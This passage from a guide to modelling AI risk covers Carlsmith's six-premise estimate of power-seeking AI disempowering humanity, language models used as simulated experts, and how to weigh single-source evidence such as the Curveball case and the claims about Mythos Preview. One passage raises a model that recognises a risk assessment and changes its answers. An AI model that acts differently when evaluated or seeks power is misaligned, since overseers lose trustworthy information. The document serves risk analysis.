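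In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI apparently reduced the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop occurs because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. In the example of the gang's attempts, narrowing the range from 2–18 to 2–6 while keeping the most likely value at four lowers the mean from six to four, even though nobody has argued that the gang will make fewer attempts.

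Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding the step of an attack that AI helps with most, and for showing experts where they disagree. The result for the two odd scenarios suggests that even comparisons need checking when the ranges come from simulated experts.

### The dispute over long chains

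Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to underestimate the risk. The best-known example of this method is the six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022; draft released April 2021). Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% |
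| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith wrote that the central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*.

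In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) praised the report's reasoning but called its 5% estimate "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith requires six conditions to be true together, whereas Soares describes several conditions, any one of which could lead to catastrophe. In the hospital case, Carlsmith's structure corresponds to adding another step to the chain, and Soares's to adding the dishonest employee as a second pathway.

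A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy". Critics use this term for the two problems already described, steps that aren't really necessary and a reluctance to give probabilities close to 100%, and for a third, that people may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If AI systems had already caused enormous damage by seeking power, people would have learned that their safeguards were failing, and should think the next one more likely to fail. The hospital team would make this mistake if it used 30% for C instead of 46%.

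Defenders reply that multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if every step is necessary and every probability takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith also argued that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true.

To test for the bias, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer and acknowledged having become used to thinking in six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice, so it is a good idea to try more than one version.

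Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% can also make a risk look too high. Suppose an analyst lists ten unrelated pathways to a disaster and gives each a 95% chance of not happening. The chance that at least one happens is then about 40%. If the right figure for each is 99%, the chance is only about 10%, so the analyst's estimate is about four times too high. Critics of long chains are right that this reluctance is a common error, but they haven't shown that every long calculation comes out too low.

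SaferAI sees a trade-off in how finely to divide a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step a safeguard should target. But an expert who estimates a whole stage at once, such as the chance that a state's hackers get into a network, can draw on experience of how often they succeed by any method. Analysts who split that stage into specific methods will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so the combined result describes no attack that could really happen.

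A small team can do both with little effort. Before the hospital team discusses the steps, each member should privately write down a direct estimate of the chance of a $1 billion loss. If someone's direct estimate is 10% but their estimates for the steps multiply to 2%, either the diagram is missing a pathway they have in mind or one of the two estimates is careless. When asking about each step, the facilitator should describe the situation so far: "Criminals have the agent, and they are already inside the supplier's network. What is the chance that defenders fail to contain them?"

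### Domain experts, forecasters and simulated experts

Suitable domain experts are scarce, and their time is expensive. SaferAI found that a single scenario could take up to a month of their part-time work. Skilled forecasters are easier to find and are practised at turning vague beliefs into probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, some match specialists on certain estimation tasks, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI model would help with a technical step in an attack. SaferAI had forecasters question the domain experts during the discussion, which is a sensible role because it doesn't require forecasters to know the subject better than the experts do.

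Language models that play experts are far cheaper than human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Each panel predicted one AI agent's hidden score from the other agents' scores. With the two strongest language models tested, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

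The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They also relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The hospital team is asking about an agent that hasn't been released, so a simulated panel would know much less about it. Predicting what criminals will achieve with the agent is also harder than predicting a benchmark score.

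For questions with no known answer, researchers can only compare simulated experts with human ones. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human studies, two on cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels, and found agreement on most quantities. The largest differences were in distant predictions and open-ended counts. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences add up. The humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was in some cases more than ten times higher. (These studies aren't fully independent, since Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber report.)

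Nobody knows which side is closer to the truth. SaferAI's simulated experts tended to agree with the more cautious humans, who doubted that much can be inferred about real attacks from puzzle solving. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, so a team that used only simulated experts might never notice the disagreement that split the pilot. Five experts simulated by one model don't provide five independent opinions, because they all rely on the same training data.

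The simulated experts also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. SaferAI told them that the imagined AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Raising that difficulty should never have lowered their estimates of how much the AI would help attackers, but sometimes it did.

Jackson and colleagues have a more basic worry, which they call "epistemic circularity". A language model that estimates how dangerous language models are shares its origins with what it is measuring. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and change its answers. Even if it doesn't, any blind spot in its training could affect both its behaviour and its estimate of the danger. The good benchmark results don't rule out these problems, because a model could predict scores honestly and still be wrong about its own risks. Policymakers may also trust a model's estimates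 less than human experts' estimates, even if they are equally accurate.

The hospital team shouldn't ask the agent it is assessing to estimate its own risk, for the same reason it doesn't let the developer's employee contribute to the final estimates. A model from another developer would be better, though it may have been trained on much of the same data.

Simulated experts are probably safest to use for testing the questions before the human experts answer them. When Lorenz and Fritz looked into why the simulated and human answers on ransomware differed, they found that the question was ambiguous about which earlier steps had already succeeded. They reworded it, and the new answers were consistent. The hospital team could find such problems in an hour. It should keep the simulated estimates out of the average and show them to the members only after the first round, so that nobody anchors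 on them.

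## Working with evidence from one source or behind classification

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The agencies relied heavily on reports that Iraq was making the weapons in mobile laboratories. Nearly all of those reports came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story.

Curveball is an extreme case of single-source evidence, which traces back to one origin however many reports repeat it. Teams that model AI risk often have to use such evidence. A developer may be the only one who can test an unreleased model, a government may classify what it knows about an attack, and dozens of articles may repeat what either announces.

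### How one man's story came to look confirmed

Curveball told his story to German intelligence officers, who passed it to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but wouldn't let Americans question him. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, the Germans also refused to vouch for the information or hand over the interview transcripts, and only one American had ever seen him.

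A presidential commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq describes what went wrong with the source known as Curveball. The Germans had said that he spoke no English, but the American who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's collectors sent out almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. They saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. But analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and a liar with the right training can invent a story that is both.

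Other evidence seemed to support him:

| Apparent support | What it was worth |
|---|---|
| One report from another asylum seeker | The man took it back in October 2003 |
| One report from a source linked to an Iraqi exile group | The DIA declared the source a fabricator in May 2002 but didn't withdraw the report, so analysts began using it again in July |
| One report from a fourth source, about fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The commission called this source problematic too, but kept the details classified |
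| Images of the sites he described | They showed that the places existed, and at one site they showed a wall where he said the trucks drove |
| American contractors copied his design, and it worked | Iraq could have built such a laboratory, which doesn't show that it did |

The agencies' main report attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", and even insiders assumed there were several. In autumn 2002 a representative of the German service warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he was sure there were other sources.

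An aide to the CIA's deputy director understood how much depended on Curveball. Without him, the aide later told the commission, the case rested on one other human source, "but not much more". In December 2002 the aide called a meeting at which one CIA manager argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. An analyst, who knew the case best, defended him and won the argument. The doubts grew milder as people wrote them down and passed them up the hierarchy, and officials later disagreed about who had heard them. The commission found no evidence that they reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who repeated Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

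After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. He also claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, when he wasn't in Iraq. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports two months later. The commission concluded that one unchecked source had seemed sufficient because the agencies already believed that Iraq had such weapons.

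Britain had received Curveball's claims through the same channel. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that the reports of those claims had also got an important technical detail wrong, which British officers discovered when they questioned him after the war. The laboratories he described would have made a wet slurry, which doesn't keep as long as dried agent and isn't suitable for stockpiling. So even if everything he said had been true, it would not have supported the British assessment that Iraq held recently made stocks.

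The British government also thought it had found confirmation. In September 2002 a second informant described mobile fermentation units, supposedly for making animal feed and other food. The informant was suspicious of them but did not connect them with weapons. That month, in a passage about biological weapons, the government told the public that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq's military had developed mobile facilities.

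### Why no table or diagram corrects a false input

None of the methods described earlier would have shown the analysts whether Curveball had made up his reports, because these methods only work out what follows from the evidence. In a table of competing hypotheses, each report would have been consistent with the explanation that Iraq had mobile laboratories. A Bayesian network would have combined the reports with correct arithmetic and given that explanation a high probability. A panel of experts would have read the same reports and probably agreed with one another.

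They can even make a false input more persuasive, because a table with 100 rows looks better supported than one with a single row. In the experiments on ACH, people tended to treat duplicated facts as separate evidence.

The analysts also had a way to dismiss contrary evidence. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so when images showed a wall across the trucks' supposed route, analysts suggested that it might be a temporary structure meant to fool them. When years of searches found no laboratories, a CIA memorandum concluded that they were "well hidden". If a search would probably fail whether or not the laboratories existed, its failure isn't evidence either way, and the claim rests entirely on the original source. The analysts didn't take this into account. A hospital team makes the same mistake if it finds no sign that criminals use the agent and concludes that they must be hiding it well.

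A diagram can at least show that several reports share an origin, if the team gives the source its own box:

```
               ┌──→ report 1
A ──→ source ──┼──→ report 2
               └──→ report 3
```

Once the team knows what the source claims, a second or third report that only repeats the claim doesn't change the probability of A. But the team can't draw the source in its model until someone discovers that it exists.

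### Three reports and one consultant

In the hospital case, suppose a security company, a newspaper and a government bulletin all report that criminal groups have a capable AI agent (A). The team thinks each report had a 90% chance of appearing if A is true and a 30% chance if A is false, so each report is three times as likely if A is true.

The team started with a 50% probability for A, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the reports are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. On the team's earlier estimates, the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is 4% if criminals have the agent and 0.1% if they don't, so

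risk = 0.1% + 3.9% × P(A).

The risk rises from 2.05% to 3.9%.

Then a team member makes some phone calls and finds that all three reports rely on one consultant, who investigates break-ins. The odds are now only 3 to 1, so the probability of A is 75% and the risk is 3.0%.

The consultant may also be wrong in a way that has nothing to do with A, perhaps because of a rumour or because alarming claims bring in clients. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the consultant would have said the same thing whatever the truth. The chance of hearing the claim is then

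if A is true: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93

if A is false: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51

The claim is now only about 1.8 times as likely if A is true as if A is false, so the probability of A is 65% and the risk is 2.6%.

| How the team treats the three reports | P(A) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them | 50% | 2.05% |
| Three independent sources | 96% | 3.9% |
| A 50% chance that they share one origin | 83% | 3.3% |
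| One origin | 75% | 3.0% |
| One origin, with a 30% chance of saying the same whatever the truth | 65% | 2.6% |

The row for a 50% chance of a shared origin may be the most useful in practice, because a team often can't find out where a report came from. In that row, the three reports together are only five times as likely if A is true as if it is false. That is much closer to the ratio of 3 for a single report than to the 27 for three independent ones, though a team might expect the evidence to be worth about half as much as independent reports. If A is false, most of the chance of seeing three mistaken reports comes from the possibility that they share an origin, because one mistake can easily appear in three places but three separate sources would seldom all make it.

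More detail from the consultant can't make up for doubt about the consultant. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the consultant would make the claim whether or not A is true, and that otherwise the consultant is never wrong. The consultant would then be certain to make the claim if A is true, and 30% likely to make it if A is false. Because the claim would be only 3.3 times as likely if A is true as if A is false, the probability of A could not pass 77%, however many reports the consultant gave. To raise that limit, the team has to learn something about the consultant, for example by asking to see the records of the break-ins. If what they learned reduced the 30% to 10%, the limit would rise to 91%.

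Hearing the claim should also make the team slightly more suspicious of the consultant, because a source who would make the claim whatever the evidence is more likely to have made it than one who reports only what the evidence supports. With these numbers, the probability that the consultant is unreliable rises from 30% to 42%.

Adding a second source helps more than replacing the first with a better one, provided the two are independent. Three independent consultants, each with the same 30% flaw, would bring the probability of A to 86%.

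### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Few outsiders could check this because, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to keep attackers from misusing the model.

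Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger after Anthropic's announcement, though some security specialists thought the reaction was overblown. It gives the number of flaws as thousands, while Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives it as tens of thousands. Both articles describe Anthropic's announcement, so a team that cited both would have two different numbers from one source.

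In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. The announcement had mentioned the two skills together.

The evidence for exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some of the scores came from Anthropic and others from outsiders. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body with its own access to the model, reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

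The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so part of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

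Sorted by origin, the evidence looks like this:

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Where it comes from | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser | Anthropic | Companies with access, and the makers of the software |
| It is much better at simulated attacks with several steps | AI Security Institute | Other testers with access |
| Recorded flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply | Public records | Anyone |
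| It found little that was new in curl | The maintainers of curl | Anyone who can read the program |

The review also shows why a team should check exactly what each source tested. Some people had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some of the tests behind this claim used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Other tests were so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference.

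The hospital team could use the evidence on exploits to raise its estimate of how often intruders with such an agent would succeed (B). The team can learn little about A from this evidence, because only a few large companies can use the model and criminals don't have it yet.

### The espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that would help other defenders look for the same attackers. Without those traces, outsiders had little chance of confirming who the attackers were or how much of the work the AI had done.

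The objection doesn't show that the report was wrong. Anthropic had the records of what its model did, so it was in the best position to know. It also had reasons both to promote the story and to play it down, since the story makes the model look capable and the company's safeguards look weak. A team can reasonably treat the report as good evidence that attackers used an AI agent in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence for the 80% to 90% figure. That figure depends on how Anthropic counted the work, and an outside evaluator with access to the records could check it without publishing them.

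### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic has also published dangerous-sounding research in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

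*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders can check some attacks far more easily than others. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The improvement against AES makes an attack somewhat faster, but the attack is still impractical to run. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

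The public got much less information in December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. They said this was not "an immediate and widespread threat" but did not explain what the companies had discovered. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

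Many organisations then supported the warning. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* lists eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "No, we can’t give you all the details yet." In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of the NCSC, called the discovery new and valid. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes this as "another independent confirmation".

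Three US government bodies, eight companies and the NCSC may all be describing the work of two companies, though a hurried reader could count them as 12 sources. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, each discovery strongly supports the other.

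Whitehouse's remark adds much only if the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the result themselves. Their check would be almost as good as a separate discovery, since a valid proof stays valid whoever found it. If Whitehouse was passing on what the Americans had told the NCSC, the remark adds very little. The findings are easier to deal with than Curveball's claims, which depended on one man's honesty, because a few trusted experts could settle in private whether the result holds.

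A company can sometimes prove a claim to outsiders without revealing its method. If it claims it can recover secret keys, outsiders could give it encrypted test messages and check whether it can decrypt them. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that makes an attack faster but still far too slow to carry out.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a more alarming account without naming its sources. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The joint statement mentions neither this nor Google. A team should record the two accounts separately because they make different claims.

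The practical effect on the hospital team is probably small, because its question covers one year and the government and the companies agree that the danger isn't immediate. The team can add to its register the assumption that criminals won't be able to break the supplier's encryption this year, and review it when somebody publishes more.

### Tracing a claim and running the model without it

For each piece of evidence that could change its advice, the team should find out:

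- who first saw or measured the thing, and which version of the AI system they used
- how many people passed the claim on, and whether it changed on the way
- who else could check it, and whether they have
- what the source gains if people believe it.

The answers belong beside the assumptions and estimates that depend on the source. Otherwise the team can't tell which ones to revise if the source turns out to be wrong. When the DIA declared the exile group's source a fabricator, it sent out a notice but did not attach it to the original report, so analysts had to remember the notice. The commission also found that the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper relied on. A team of six can keep such a record in one extra column of its register.

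The team then recalculates the result without the source or anything that depends on it. Without the consultant, the probability of A returns to 50% and the risk to 2.05%. A regulator with a limit of 3.5% would object to the release only if the team had counted the three reports as independent, so the team should determine whether they are independent before it advises the regulator.

The health ministry's choice depends less on the consultant's evidence. On the team's earlier assumptions about the two safeguards, a second supplier would reduce the risk by 1.0 percentage points if the team ignores the consultant and by 1.3 if it gives the consultant the partial credit calculated above. Withholding the agent would reduce the risk by only about 0.2 points in either case. The ministry can therefore choose the second supplier without deciding whether to trust the consultant.

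The team should report the result both with and without the source, and explain which part of the difference comes from that source. If the consultant is right, leaving out the claim understates the risk.

This calculation is harder to do without bias if everyone has already read the evidence. An expert who knows what the consultant said may give a high estimate for A because of it, while believing that the estimate rests on other grounds. The team can avoid this by collecting private estimates before it shows anyone the disputed source. If everyone on the team has already seen the source, the team could ask an outside expert who hasn't.

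### A subgroup that can see the evidence

When evidence is secret, two or three team members can examine it on behalf of the others. They need a security clearance to see government secrets, and usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see a developer's records. The others have to rely on their judgement, so the whole team should agree beforehand what this subgroup will report back.

The subgroup that has seen the secret evidence should estimate how many times more likely that evidence is if A is true than if A is false. If it only announced a new probability for A, the others wouldn't know how much of that figure came from the secret evidence and how much from articles they had already counted. Suppose the subgroup estimates that the evidence is twice as likely if A is true. The probability of A then rises from 65%, the figure based on public evidence, to 78%, and the risk becomes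 3.2%.

That is correct only if the secret evidence has a separate origin. A classified report may rely on the same consultant as the newspaper, in which case the figures should stay at 65% and 2.6%. Only the subgroup can notice this overlap, so checking for it is probably the subgroup's most important job.

The subgroup has to see information about the source as well as the report itself. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, repeats Butler's finding that the officials who assessed the intelligence on Iraq were not fully aware of key informants' background and access. They had permission to read the secret reports but couldn't judge why the informants were talking. If a source is too sensitive to identify, the subgroup can at least ask whether anyone independent has questioned that person, and whether the person saw what they reported or heard about it.

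Like the full team, the subgroup should start from separate written estimates, and its members should report any disagreement in their own words. At the CIA, the doubts about Curveball became weaker each time someone else summarised them. The subgroup also needs someone with the right technical knowledge, because a cleared official who isn't a cryptographer could read the December findings and learn little more than the public did.

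Secret evidence also creates a social risk, because a member who has seen it can end any argument with "if you knew what I know", and the others can't answer. The facilitator could therefore limit the subgroup that has seen the evidence to questions the evidence concerns. The subgroup may know more than the hospital manager about what criminals have, but it has learned nothing from the evidence about how hospitals cope without their computers.

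### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some reasons for secrecy are strong. A working method for breaking encryption would help every attacker who read it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the AI companies' work. Revealing a human source can get people killed, and CIA officers warned in 2003 that Curveball's family in Iraq would be in danger if anyone exposed him. A few months of secrecy can also give defenders time to fix a weakness.

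Secrecy can exclude the people most likely to find a mistake. In September 2002, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service received a report that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. To protect a new source, it showed the report to very few people, and the government's own technical experts weren't among them. The report helped persuade officials preparing the public case against Iraq. The service withdrew it in July 2003 because the chain of people who supplied it had been discredited. The Butler Review of the intelligence later concluded that protecting a source should not keep technical reports from the best available experts.

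A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate result about codes designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers examined it almost at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported their view that the threat was still largely hypothetical. Only the few people with access to the restricted findings can judge them in the same way.

Secrecy also makes the lack of a public warning hard to interpret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without explaining why. The hospital team therefore shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as strong evidence that a model is safe. It should ask how likely it would be to hear about a problem if there were one.

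Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, a team can give different readers different amounts of detail. Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" of AI risk models. For the hospital case, the tiers might be:

| Readers | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The question, the diagram, the definitions, the assumptions, the estimates based on public evidence, and a list of the boxes that also use secret evidence |
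| The regulator and outside reviewers who promise confidentiality | All the estimates, the reasons for them, and how much each depends on a single source |
| The cleared subgroup | The secret evidence and what is known about its sources |

An outside critic who sees only the structure, and none of the secret evidence, can still notice a missing pathway, such as the dishonest employee, or an arrow that the team forgot. These mistakes can matter as much as a wrong probability.

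The team has to be careful about which numbers it publishes together. If readers know that the risk is 0.1% without the agent and 4% with it, they can work back from a total of 3.2% and find that the team's probability for A is just under 80%. By comparing this with the published 65%, they can calculate how strong the secret evidence is. Publishing the total as a broad band, such as 2% to 4%, hides both figures and still gives the public a rough idea of the risk. Sometimes the structure is sensitive too. A detailed diagram of how an intruder might get past one particular supplier would help criminals, so the public version should show that part as a single box.

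Whoever restricts the evidence should have to give a reason and a date for reconsidering the restriction. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027. As other organisations do the same, publishing the methods will become less dangerous. It will still do some harm, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, according to the NSA. The hospital team can put the date in its register and ask again then.

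## Criticising the finished model and recording disagreement

By the time a team has a diagram and a set of probabilities, its members have spent weeks explaining the model to one another, so they are badly placed to see its flaws. The hospital team puts the yearly risk of a $1 billion loss at about 2%. Before a regulator or ministry relies on that figure, people outside the team should look for errors in the reasoning behind it, and the team should find out which inputs affect it most.

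### Reviewers who did not build the model

Reviewers who are asked whether a model looks right will usually say that it does. They find more if the team gives them definite tasks:

- recalculate the result from the inputs
- describe a way the harm could happen that the diagram can't represent
- pick the least believable estimate and replace it, with reasons
- say what finding would make them reject the model's advice.

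Touzet and colleagues outline a version of this for regulators, who would compare the results of a developer's audited risk model with a preset limit. A small team can manage with two or three outsiders for a day, as long as they can see enough of the evidence to disagree with the team's model.

The team can also test the reviewers by planting errors, as SaferAI did, and use the result to estimate how many real mistakes remain. Suppose it tells the reviewers that it has planted four errors, including a deleted arrow from the agent to the failure of containment (A to C). They find three of the four, along with six real mistakes. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate, there were about eight, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because the builders also missed the real mistakes, which suggests that these are harder to spot than the planted ones.

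### How outside graders judged company frameworks

Outsiders can only criticise what a company has written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks are broader than threat models, but they should explain how a company identifies and models the ways its systems could cause harm.

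SaferAI's graders used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

The median score on risk identification, which includes risk modelling, was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which would be the missing pathways in a causal model. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, a company can't use even an excellent risk estimate to establish that an AI model is too dangerous to release.

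When grading, Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment appeared in the document, so a company with a careful private threat model could still score badly. They did not judge how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. The criteria also follow a framework whose lead author was one of the graders, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of good practice.

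Vague wording is harder to excuse. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write promises that are hard to break. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned something or merely lowered their standards.

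### Finding the inputs that change the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, the team changes its inputs and watches how far the result moves. The simplest kind changes one input at a time, from the lowest value the team finds plausible to the highest. With invented ranges, the hospital model gives these results:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Yearly risk across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
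| A: criminals have a capable agent | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.9% to 3.2% |
| B: intrusion, with the agent | 40% | 15% to 60% | 0.8% to 3.1% |
| B: intrusion, without it | 5% | 1% to 10% | 2.0% to 2.1% |
| C: containment fails, with the agent | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.9% to 3.3% |
| C: containment fails, without it | 10% | 5% to 30% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| D: losses pass $1 billion after C | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.5% to 4.1% |

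The two estimates for criminals without the agent make little difference, so the team can stop arguing about them. D matters most, although a team of security and AI specialists may have spent the least time on it. For a regulator with a limit of 1% a year, the team should probably spend the next day studying what past hospital shutdowns cost.

The health ministry should spend that day differently. It is still choosing between withholding the agent and paying for a second supplier, which halves D. Every pathway in the model runs through D, so changing D changes the value of both safeguards in the same proportion. The second supplier therefore keeps its fivefold advantage whether D is 5% or 40%.

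The effect of withholding the agent could reverse the ministry's choice. To beat the second supplier, withholding would have to bring the probability of A below about 24%. Finding this break-even point is often more useful than narrowing a range, because it gives the team a simpler question to answer. Here, they need to judge whether withholding one agent could halve the chance that criminals have any good one. If substitutes are easy to find, it couldn't, and the ministry doesn't need a more exact figure.

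Changing one input at a time can also understate the uncertainty when inputs are related. If the agent is better than expected, both B and C will be higher. Moving the two together gives a range from about 0.4% to 4.9%, wider than the range for any single input, so the team should change related inputs together. It should also repeat the analysis with each member's own estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same across different sets of expert answers. If it does, the model is at least coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world.

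Sensitivity analysis can't reveal a box that is missing from the model. Adding the dishonest employee raised the risk to 3.0%, a larger increase than most plausible changes to a single estimate would produce. The team could only discover this by drawing another pathway.

### A rival model of the same harm

The team can also test the structure by having someone model the same harm without seeing the diagram. A colleague might start from insurance records. Suppose these cover 100 shared suppliers over ten years and include four losses on this scale, or 0.4% a year for each supplier. If the colleague thinks AI has tripled the rate of such losses, the rival estimate is 1.2% a year.

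The two models' estimates differ by almost a factor of two, but both are above a limit of 1%, so the regulator would get the same answer from either. If the limit were 1.5%, the team would have to find out why the estimates differ. Jackson and colleagues think such disagreement is useful because it shows which structural assumptions matter. They also argue that agreement on the ranking of several safeguards may matter more for a decision than agreement on the exact amount of damage.

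Agreement between the models is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions. Suppose the security specialist who supplied the team's estimates for B also gave the colleague the idea that AI has tripled the losses. If the specialist is wrong, both models are wrong in the same direction.

A formula from statistics shows how quickly this overlap reduces the value of extra models. If *n* models have errors of about the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging

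n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. With a correlation of 0.8, five models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.25.

Nobody will know the true correlation between the models, but the team can list the experts, data sets and assumptions each pair shares. Shared assumptions can also make the models' rankings agree. For example, any model that assumes criminals can easily find a substitute for the agent will give withholding it a low rank.

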